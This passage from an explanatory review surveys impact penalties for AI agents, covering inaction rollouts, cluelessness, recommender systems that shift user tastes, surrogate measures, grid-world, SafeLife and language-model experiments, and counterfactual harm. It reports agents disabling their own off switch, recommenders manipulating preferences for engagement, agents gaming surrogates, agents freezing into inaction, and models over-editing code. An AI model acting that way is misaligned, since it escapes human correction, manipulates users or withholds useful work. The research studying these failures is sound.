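To catch the breakage, the program runs two inaction rollouts when the robot acts. Each simulates what happens if the robot does nothing more. One starts from the actual state, with the vase on the belt, and the vase breaks after two steps. The other starts from the baseline state, with the vase on the shelf, and the vase stays there.

Krakovna and colleagues turn each rollout into a single number, its *rollout value*:

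RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state k steps into the rollout from s, and the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. V is the value of a state by the designer's chosen measure, such as how easily the agent could reach some other state from it, and γ is the discount factor. The weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1, so a rollout whose states all have value 1 also has value 1. The penalty depends on the difference between the two rollout values.

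Suppose a state is worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. The rollout value of the baseline is 1. If the vase on the belt breaks after n steps, only the first n terms are nonzero, and they add up to 1 − γⁿ. The penalty before weighting is the difference, γⁿ.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 0.81 for a vase that breaks after 2 steps and about 0.005 for one that breaks after 50 steps. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 increases the penalty for the later break to about 0.6.

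Suppose the weight β is 5 and the robot loses 1 point for the extra step of reaching round the vase. At a discount factor of 0.9, the weighted penalty is about 4 for the two-step belt, so the robot reaches round, but about 0.03 for the 50-step belt, so the robot uses the belt. At 0.99, the penalty for the 50-step belt is about 3, and the robot reaches round again. With these numbers, the penalty protects the vase if it would break within 15 steps at 0.9, or within 160 steps at 0.99.

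A discounted penalty gives little weight to late harm, just as a discounted reward does. A designer could use a higher discount factor for the penalty than for the task, but the penalty would then depend more on forecasts of the distant future, which are usually less reliable.

### Checking a single future moment

Turner and colleagues use a simpler method, which compares the two rollouts at one chosen future step. Harm that arrives by then isn't discounted for delay, but later harm is ignored. If the chosen step is ten steps away, the two-step belt gets the full penalty of 1 and the 50-step belt gets no penalty.

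A single check can also miss a change in timing. Suppose the belt would break the vase at step 2, and otherwise a visitor would knock it off its shelf at step 8. The vase is broken in both rollouts by step 10, so a check at that step shows no difference. The rollout values differ by 0.9² − 0.9⁸, or about 0.38, because the vase would otherwise have stayed whole for six more steps.

In the grid worlds that Turner and colleagues used, the length of the rollout made little difference as long as it was long enough for the relevant event to happen. An agent without rollouts failed one of the five tests. It disabled its off switch unless the researchers gave the penalty a weight above 1, because the effect of disabling the switch came too late to count toward the penalty.

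The full sum is harder to calculate. Krakovna and colleagues used a method that assumes nothing happens by chance. That isn't true in the off-switch world, which they took from Turner and colleagues, so they have no results for rollouts there.

### What the agent and other people do next

An inaction rollout simulates what happens if the agent stops acting, which agents rarely do. Vika describes an agent that has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving even if the agent does nothing. A rollout from the moment of accelerating therefore includes the collision, and the agent is penalized for it then, even if it is going to brake. After that, the collision is the default, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake.

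In a comment on the same post, Vika suggests simulating the agent's own plan instead. The program picks a random number of steps, simulates both the plan and doing nothing for that long, and compares the results. The plan includes braking, so an agent that is going to brake isn't penalized for a collision. But this requires a better model, because it has to predict the effects of every action the agent might take, not just what happens when the agent does nothing.

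The simulation also has to include other people. Somebody might see the vase on the belt and rescue it, in which case a model that leaves people out would wrongly predict a breakage. Or somebody might find the shelf empty and spend an hour looking for the vase, which the same model would miss. Predicting how an action will change what people want or believe is even harder, although such changes may outlast all the agent's other effects.

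### Effects that nobody can predict

Simulating further into the future would not solve the problem, because almost any action changes the distant future. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. The moving air eventually changes the weather, which delays the conception of a child by a few seconds. A child with different genes is born, and the world takes a different course. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact should count only effects that somebody could predict.

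Predictability isn't enough by itself. The AI that has slightly disturbed the planets' orbits can estimate the result a billion years ahead, but nobody cares about that result. Discounting would remove it from the penalty, but it would also remove any distant effect that people do care about.

Philosophers call the difficulty of judging acts by unknowable consequences *cluelessness*. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* set out the argument. An act that affects which people will exist has enormous consequences that nobody can trace. Many important acts affect who will exist, and many trivial ones lead to acts that do. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.

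In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the example of somebody who stops to help an old lady across the road. The two of them delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a different child that day than they otherwise would have. Everything that child does is partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

Greaves argues that an act's effects don't fade with time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. Nor do the good and bad effects tend to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, and this distance grows as the number of effects increases. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

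The main reply is that a decision requires only expected values, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking on, and neither story is more plausible. If both get the same probability, they cancel out when we compare expected values, and the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit to the old lady.

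Lenman objects that this reply relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. For example, the chance that a book of unknown colour is red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten different colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some narrower version must be right, since we rely on one when we expect an unfamiliar coin to land heads half the time. The case of the old lady is equally clear, because each story about helping her has an exact counterpart about walking on.

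Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events works the same way for an impact penalty. The vase breaks in nearly every simulated future in which the robot uses the belt and in very few of the others, while storms and dictators should be about as common in both groups. The penalty still misses any damage the agent's model doesn't predict, so a designer who relies on it also has to make sure the agent predicts well.

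Expected values are less help when there is evidence on both sides. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the children's lives saved, but saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good in the long run and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. An AI system could predict a large effect, but whether it predicted a benefit or a harm would depend on how its model weighted the arguments.

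Other philosophers disagree about how much cluelessness there is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Burch-Brown is more optimistic in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the results of a single act.

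The problem also affects moral theories that forbid doing harm. In *The Paralysis Argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill argue that if everyday actions have such large long-run effects, a rule against causing harm implies, absurdly, that we should do as little as possible. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that impact penalties face the same problem in chaotic environments. One reader replied that the rule against harm should cover only foreseeable effects, which is also Naiff and Goel's answer for AI. Mogensen and MacAskill prefer to accept a demanding duty to do good, focused on the long term.

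### Recommender systems that change people's tastes

Some late effects are more complex than a falling vase but not chaotic. For example, a recommender system shows a user lists of items to pick from, and over time those lists can change what the user likes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system trained to maximize engagement over a long period has an incentive to shift users towards the easier ones.

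Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting these shifts before anybody uses the system. Their method has three steps:

1. A neural network learns from records of past lists and choices to estimate a user's current tastes. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the researchers assume a rule that links them to choices, in which users are more likely to pick items they like more.
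2. The program simulates the user's choice from a list produced by the new recommender, adds that choice to the user's history, and estimates the tastes again. Repeating this gives a forecast of how the tastes will change.
3. The program compares the forecast with tastes that the researchers consider safe.

The user's tastes under a recommender can be compared with two safe defaults. One is the tastes the user had at the start, which corresponds to the starting-state baseline. The other is the tastes the user would develop if the recommender showed items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

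To measure the distance from a default, the program calculates how engaging the items the user chose are under the user's new tastes. It then subtracts how engaging the same items would have been under the default tastes. The result is large if the user now enjoys things they would otherwise have disliked.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. They compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximize the score of the next choice, with long-horizon ones. The penalized versions had to do well under all three sets of tastes, with equal weight on each. The table gives the average total scores.

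| Recommender | Engagement under the new tastes | Same items under the starting tastes | Same items under the tastes from random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards one narrow set of tastes. Users ended up choosing items that would have had no appeal to them under either default. The penalty largely prevented this and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues add up the three scores as a rough measure of true value, and this total rises from 6.33 to 16.05 with the penalty. This is weak evidence that users are better off, because the penalized system was trained to maximize that same total.

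These results come from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users. A real designer would first have to train on a learned model of users, so the researchers also tested this. Judged by the users' true tastes, the penalized long-horizon recommender scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalized one 3.36. The learned model ranked them correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A designer could use such a model to choose the safer of two systems, but approving any system that scored above, say, 7 would be risky.

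Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation is rewarded, by making users with certain tastes more predictable. The training histories contained only ten choices each, and the simulation leaves out people's beliefs about the world, which also affect their tastes. The choice of default also matters. Random lists shifted the simulated users' tastes too, in the opposite direction from the unpenalized recommenders. If the starting tastes were the only default, the system would have an incentive to stop people's tastes from changing at all, which the researchers do not want.

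### Short-term measurements that stand in for long-term results

Another approach is to try an action on real people and measure an early outcome that is usually correlated with the long-term result. Statisticians call this early measure a *surrogate*. In cancer trials, for example, tumour size may stand in for survival.

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into one forecast. Suppose a government wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils finish high school, but has only test scores so far. Older records show that each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. If an experiment finds that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5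 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

This forecast depends on three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The link between scores and graduation must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. And pupils with the same scores must be equally likely to graduate whatever their class size. The third assumption fails if small classes also build confidence that the tests don't measure.

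The vase on the belt breaks that assumption too. An intact vase one step after the robot acts is normally a good surrogate for an intact vase tomorrow, because most intact vases stay intact. But this measurement doesn't capture the danger from the belt. Also recording the vase's position would solve the problem, provided the older records included vases on belts.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. They used data from three other places to predict the programme's long-term effect on employment in Riverside from the first six quarters of results. The prediction was close to the actual effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller than the direct estimate's.

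Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine long trials of programmes such as cash grants and deworming. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. They suggest treating the forecast as a reasonable lower bound. That bound would be less reassuring for side effects, because early surveys can just as easily miss the ways a programme causes harm.

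Internet companies have the most experience with such forecasts. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that effects that look good in the short run rarely turn out bad later. At Netflix, for example, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

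The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. A company that looked only at the first month would have made the wrong choice both times.

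Hidden causes can also make a surrogate misleading. People with plenty of free time may use a service heavily both this week and next year. Heavy use this week then predicts heavy use next year, even if getting people to use the service more this week would have no lasting effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. In the worst case, a change raises engagement now and drives users away later, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

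A surrogate can also stop working once somebody tries to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company whose past experiments show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the company then sends everybody a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. An AI system trained to raise a surrogate would have an incentive to find tricks like this one.

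The experts think nothing can replace long experiments, though even a few can show whether a surrogate predicts long-term outcomes. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the results look bad, so they have less evidence on how well surrogates predict harm than on how well they predict benefits.

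## Have impact penalties worked in experiments?

Impact penalties have worked well in small simulated worlds and moderately well in one large one. The main experiments, from 2019 and 2020, used agents that learned their tasks from scratch by trial and error. Few researchers have applied such penalties to language models since then.

### Small grid worlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five grid worlds. In three of them, the agent's quickest way to the goal causes damage: it pushes a crate into a corner, bumps into a pacing person, or disables its own off switch. In the off-switch world, an agent that leaves the switch alone is shut down before it can reach the goal, which is the outcome the researchers want. The other two worlds test for offsetting, with the vase on a belt, and for interference, with the pallet.

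The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. The researchers also kept a hidden score, which subtracted 2 points for the side effect. An agent that completed the task and caused the side effect therefore scored −1, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
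| Attainable utility, planning ahead | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility, no planning | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The failures in the last row come from using inaction since the start as the baseline and counting only losses of ability, so they don't show that relative reachability is a worse measure. Turner and colleagues expect that the agent would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalized gains.

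Even in these tiny worlds, the agent without planning explored at random for 4,000 episodes to learn the auxiliary values, then trained for another 2,000. The planning agents used those values and a perfect model of the world that let them look nine steps ahead.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task bonus on two harder puzzles based on the game Sokoban. The agent has to collect coins with boxes in its way. Pushing a box against a wall saves time, but the agent can't get it out again. With no bonus, the agent caused two side effects per episode in the two-box puzzle and three in the three-box puzzle. The bonus for being able to return to the starting state failed here, as it had in the box world, because picking up a coin is irreversible.

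The future-task bonus eliminated side effects in the two-box puzzle when the program calculated it exactly. In the three-box puzzle, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural network could estimate the bonus in both puzzles, but the agent still caused 0.53 side effects per episode in one and 1.04 in the other.

### SafeLife

Those worlds contain few objects, and the damage usually happens immediately. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in such a world.

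*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests an impact penalty on an agent that walks around a grid, creating and destroying living cells. The agent earns reward for building gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. There are also green patterns, which don't affect the reward. The agent can disturb them just by walking past, because cells next to it can't come to life or die.

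At the end of each episode, a program compares the green cells with what they would have become if the agent had done nothing. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4. The score includes damage that spread after the agent had moved on.

SafeLife has billions of possible states, so giving each one a random score, as in the grid worlds, would leave the agent with far too much to learn. The researchers made a single auxiliary reward instead:

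1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps while the program records what it sees.
2. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each recorded picture into one number, from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. That number is the auxiliary reward.
3. Over the next million steps, the agent learns how much of this reward it could collect from each situation.
4. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on its real task. It pays a penalty whenever an action changes how much auxiliary reward it could collect, compared with doing nothing for one step.

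Nobody decided what the number should represent, so it is surprising that the penalty protected green cells. The researchers suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the loss. The autoencoder also seems to matter. When they replaced it with a random weighting of the picture's pixels, the penalty reduced side effects only slightly on three of the four tasks. Presumably the autoencoder's number reflects the picture's larger features because it is used to rebuild the picture, whereas a random weighting may not reflect them.

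The table compares the penalized agent with one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

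Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must cost an agent some performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may hold for a perfect agent but not for one that is still learning. Their agent learned its task unusually fast once the penalty began, so the penalty may have helped guide it, though they don't know how. (On the first task, an unpenalized agent with a different algorithm eventually earned more than the penalized one.)

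The researchers also tried a cruder method that penalized every difference from the starting state. It prevented more damage than the attainable utility penalty when the task was to remove red cells or to build among more green cells, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells kept appearing, the agent wandered around and usually earned no reward.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, the default settings left 52% of the side effects, compared with 28% in the first set. Differences between the randomly generated levels may explain this, since the appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* shows that the results depended on which levels the agent got. Most of the tests also used the same eight levels the agent had trained on. When every episode used a new level, the penalty reduced side effects by only about 22%.

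The agent performed worse with more auxiliary rewards. On the first task, it earned 30.9 points with one auxiliary reward, 9.6 with four, and almost nothing with eight. In the grid worlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects without hurting task performance, and the researchers could not explain the reversal.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The agent does damage if the penalty weight β is too low and does nothing if β is too high. The SafeLife paper measured this on the first task by changing only the final value of β.

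| Final weight | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 removed about half of the damage with almost no loss of task reward. Removing another quarter or so meant losing most of the task reward. The perfect side-effect score in the last row came from an agent that had stopped moving.

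In the 2019 grid worlds, the limit on the penalty's weight follows from the formula. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing from any auxiliary goal. The penalty therefore equals everything it could have earned from those goals after waiting one step. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by that same total, which makes it 1 before weighting. With a weight of β, reaching the goal is worth 1 − β, or 0.33 points at their default weight of 0.67. At weights above 1, this value is negative and the agent never finishes. The agent without planning left its off switch alone only at weights above 1, so no weight made it both safe in that world and useful in the others.

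A heavy penalty early in training teaches an agent to stand still before it has learned anything useful. In SafeLife, the penalty weight therefore started at 0.001 and rose steadily to 0.1, so the agent learned the task first and then how to do it with less damage.

A designer can find a suitable weight by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful, as Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019. This is safer than starting low, because the early mistakes are failures to act. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for their bonus similarly, trying eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and keeping the highest one at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or at least 90% of it when a neural network estimated the bonus.

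Both methods need only the task reward, so they would work even if nobody could measure the side effects, but they don't show how much damage remains. By this rule, a SafeLife designer who wanted at least 90% of the reward would choose 0.1 from the table, and half of the side effects would remain.

Calculating the auxiliary values took fairly little compute in SafeLife. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* reports that a training run took 8 hours on a graphics processor with the penalty and 6 without it. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward, which needed a million steps of practice. At that rate, the 30 rewards used in the grid worlds would need 30 million steps, six times as many as the whole run.

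### Smashing a vat to save a child

A 2025 study, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, again used a small grid world, this one based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats in its way but can't repair them. Some vats have a person trapped inside.

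As in attainable utility preservation, the agent learns how well it could do under several random reward functions. The researchers call this imagination. The agent receives a penalty when an action lowers these values compared with doing nothing at that step, and a bonus when an action raises the same values as calculated from the trapped person's position. It has learned that being inside a vat is bad because it gets stuck whenever it walks into one.

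The table gives results from two layouts in which a vat blocks the shortest route.

| Agent's reward | Empty vats left intact | Trapped people rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 98.7% |
| Task and penalty | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| Task, penalty and bonus | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The agent given only a task rescued people by accident, because it smashed whatever was in its way. The penalty protected the vats but ended the rescues. The person stays trapped if the agent does nothing, so leaving them there adds no penalty, while smashing the vat does. The bonus corrected this by specifying whose situation mattered. Results were weaker in other layouts. In one without a trapped person, the full method raised the share of intact vats only from 50% to 67%. The weight mattered here too, and at the lowest setting the agent went back to smashing empty vats for a shortcut.

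### Penalties for language models

Overman and Bayati adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents in May 2026 and tuned its weight to a target rate of violations. Little other work has tested impact penalties on such agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to the beliefs of an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. This penalty is one of five separate objectives, ranked so that obedience and low impact take priority over the task. The paper offers mathematical guarantees but doesn't establish how well a language model would behave under such a penalty.

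Other researchers have trained language models with simpler penalties, which rely on a list of bad actions or a known correct answer. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a small model on command-line tasks and deducted points for destructive commands, such as deleting a whole folder or database. The model averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on task success. It also ran more productive commands, about 13 per episode instead of 4. But the two models completed only about 10% and 12% of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would affect a capable agent.

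Li and Shi also found that a penalty with no task reward made success fall to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They call this the inaction trap, and it is the same failure as in the bottom row of the SafeLife table. To avoid it, they kept the task reward, added points for doing the right thing instead (such as checking a condition before acting), and showed the model a few good examples at the start.

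Penalties on unnecessary changes to computer code come closer to the original idea. Language models often rewrite far more than a repair requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, give an example of a bug that needs a change to one line, for which GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. They planted small bugs in working programs, so they knew the smallest sufficient repair, and trained a model with the reward

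r = 0.1 − e

for each repair that passed the tests, and −0.2 for each one that failed. Here e is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest repair, both as a share of the code. The smallest repair earns 0.1. Needlessly changing another 20% of the code brings the reward down to −0.1, and changing another 40% makes it −0.3, which is worse than failing. The necessary part of the change costs nothing, so the penalty gives the model no reason to leave the bug alone.

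On kinds of bug absent from the training data, the model repaired 78.2% of the programs, and its successful repairs had an average excess of 0.05. A model trained on correctness alone repaired 73.5%, with an excess of 0.19. The penalty did not harm the model's general coding ability. It also reduced the excess from 0.114 to 0.060 on real bugs in Java, a language not included in this training, although the model repaired only about 7% of those bugs with or without the training.

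*AiXapply* (2026) uses a similar penalty for a model that inserts a suggested change into a file. The reward starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each wrong line inside the part that should change and 0.35 for each altered line outside it, with a minimum of 0. Three altered lines outside that part reduce the reward to 0, and further damage then adds no penalty. The unreachability measure has the same weakness after an agent breaks its first egg.

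### What carries over to text, code and messages

The coding results are encouraging for agents that edit files. A program can measure exactly how an edit changed a file, and a model can learn to make smaller changes without getting worse at programming. But Zhu and colleagues knew the smallest repair only because they had planted the bugs themselves. Their study leaves out open-ended requests such as "tidy up this project", which have no smallest correct answer to compare with.

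Attainable utility preservation requires practice, though not a correct answer. The SafeLife agent began with 100,000 random actions, and an agent that did this with a real email account would send many random emails. The penalty also shapes only what the agent eventually learns, so Turner and colleagues warn that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. A designer would need to train it in a simulated office, with simulated colleagues who react to messages as real ones would.

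The effects of messages are also harder to measure than changes to files. If an agent replies "yes" to a request for permission to delete a database, it adds one word to its outbox, so a penalty based on the amount of changed text would be tiny. A penalty based on changes in the agent's own abilities might also be too small if the agent never uses that database. To count the loss, the penalty would have to include what the recipient does next and what other people can no longer do.

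Unlike the grid-world agents, language models can also be told to be careful. Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, testing this request on 50 combinations of model and settings. The average excess fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Future tests of impact penalties on language models should therefore compare them with a plain instruction as well as with no penalty.

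## Is a small impact the same as little harm?

A medical robot changes the world a great deal whether it cures a dying patient or poisons a healthy one. An impact penalty that measures only the distance from a world in which the robot did nothing treats the two actions alike. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) object in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that impact penalties discourage all irreversible effects, including the ones people want.

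In one of their grid worlds, a toy train stops after ten steps unless the robot gives it a new battery, and the supply of batteries is not replenished. Keeping the train running was part of the robot's reward, and without an impact penalty the robot supplied the battery. With a penalty based on either relative reachability or any change from the starting state, it did so only if the penalty's weight was small, because the penalty counted using up a battery as damage.

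Defenders of impact penalties reply that limiting impact takes less knowledge of human values. A robot doesn't have to know whether its owner loves a vase, only that breaking it would rule out many future states. Shah and colleagues explain that this often works because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a careless action is more likely to spoil them than improve them.

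The mistakes also tend to be milder. An owner who finds that the train has stopped can tell the robot to change the battery, whereas a robot that misjudges what people value may break something permanently. This defence is weaker when doing nothing is harmful, as it is for the dying patient.

### Counting only the losses

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a penalty that ignores cures. They start from a widely discussed philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Their formula for the harm is

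h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

In this formula, a is the action, x is the circumstances, y is the actual outcome, and ā is a default action, such as giving no treatment. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have had. P is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, and U is how good an outcome is for the person affected. The "max" drops every case in which the default would have been no better. This is a counterfactual in Pearl's strict sense because the probability depends on the actual outcome.

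Swapping the two U terms gives a matching formula for benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make the agent more cautious, they subtract λh from the utility, where λ is a weight the designer chooses. The agent then accepts extra harm only if the extra benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large.

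### Two drugs with the same recovery rate

Suppose half of the patients with a disease recover untreated. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. The second drug cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction that occurs at random. The table shows the outcomes for 100 patients on each drug.

| Without treatment | With the drug | First drug | Second drug |
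|---|---|---|---|
| Would have died | Recovers | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died | Dies | 20 | 10 |
| Would have recovered | Recovers | 50 | 40 |
| Would have recovered | Dies | 0 | 10 |

Only the bottom row counts as harm, so the expected harm is 0 for the first drug and 0.1 for the second. Richens and colleagues get the same figures. The benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so each drug improves on no treatment by 0.3. An agent that considers only recovery rates would not prefer either drug, but with any λ above 0 it would prefer the first. If only the second drug were available, the agent would still give it as long as λ was below 3.

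An impact penalty that counted every changed fate would also favour the first drug, which changes 30 fates instead of 50. But all 30 changes are cures, so if the penalty for each were greater than the value of a life saved, the agent would withhold a drug that never injures anybody.

The harm figure of 0.1 assumes that the allergy strikes at random. If only patients who would have died anyway were allergic, the harm would be 0, and if only patients who would have recovered were allergic, it would be 0.2. A trial would show 80% recovery in all three cases, so it could only put limits on the harm.

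Avoiding risk differs from avoiding harm. In another example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100, though the actual return could be much higher or lower. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 through a clever trade, or cancel the investment and return $80 to her. An assistant that penalizes variation in the return never chooses the guaranteed $10. It resizes the investment if the penalty is light and cancels it if the penalty is heavy, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalizes harm chooses the guaranteed $10 once the penalty weight λ is high enough.

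### Can an ordinary reward avoid harm?

A designer could penalize a death after the second drug more heavily than a death after the first. That works while conditions stay the same, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such adjustment works under all conditions.

An objective is *factual* if it scores only the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. Most rewards are factual, including those learned from people's ratings. An action is *strictly harmful* if another action would be at least as good for the person on average and cause less expected harm. According to the theorem, for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise makes the agent's best policy strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains under the new conditions. An agent that maximizes utility minus weighted harm (λh) never chooses a strictly harmful action.

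The theorem assumes that the objective stays fixed when conditions change and that the agent has at least two actions besides the default. It also assumes that no action's worst outcome is better than another's best, and that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

To see how the proof works, suppose a third drug also brings recovery to 80%, with a harm of 0.1. The second drug is less harmful than the third if the allergy to it affects only patients who would have died anyway, but more harmful if the allergy affects only patients who would have recovered anyway. The recovery rates are the same in both cases, so a factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both, and in one of them it can lead the agent to choose the more harmful drug.

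The same example shows the theorem's limits. An agent that reasons counterfactually couldn't use recovery rates to tell these two worlds apart either. It does better in the theorem because it has the correct causal model of why patients recover or die. With the wrong model, it could make the same mistake. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes this dependence on the model explicit by defining expected harm relative to the agent's own internal model.

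The proof also relies on actions having uncertain outcomes. If every outcome were certain, an agent that maximized the person's true utility would never leave her worse off than the default. The theorem shows only that a bad change of conditions exists, not how likely it is or how much harm would follow.

It therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that an agent that scores only outcomes can't be relied on to avoid needless harm when outcomes are uncertain and conditions may change. It doesn't show that a lack of counterfactual comparison caused the deletion of 48,000 files. A failure of prediction explains that deletion better.

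### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model of how much symptoms improve at each dose, based on several randomized trials. They counted a patient as harmed if the patient's symptoms were worse than they would have been without the drug.

The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. A somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%.

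Putting the paper's parameters into its formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 milligrams, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. Because this harm is so small, λ has to be large to make a difference. The calculation covers only the symptoms the drug is meant to treat, not the drug's other effects. It also assumes that the part of a patient's progress unrelated to the drug would have been the same at any dose, which no trial can check.

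The researchers then changed the model so that untreated patients varied widely and higher doses reduced the variation. An agent that penalized variation now chose doses that were less effective and more harmful than the dose with the best average result. This result is an example of the theorem, although the researchers designed the change to produce it.

### Disputes about defaults and causes

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) raises two main objections. The first concerns *pre-emption*, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. In the paper's example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so by a simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm.

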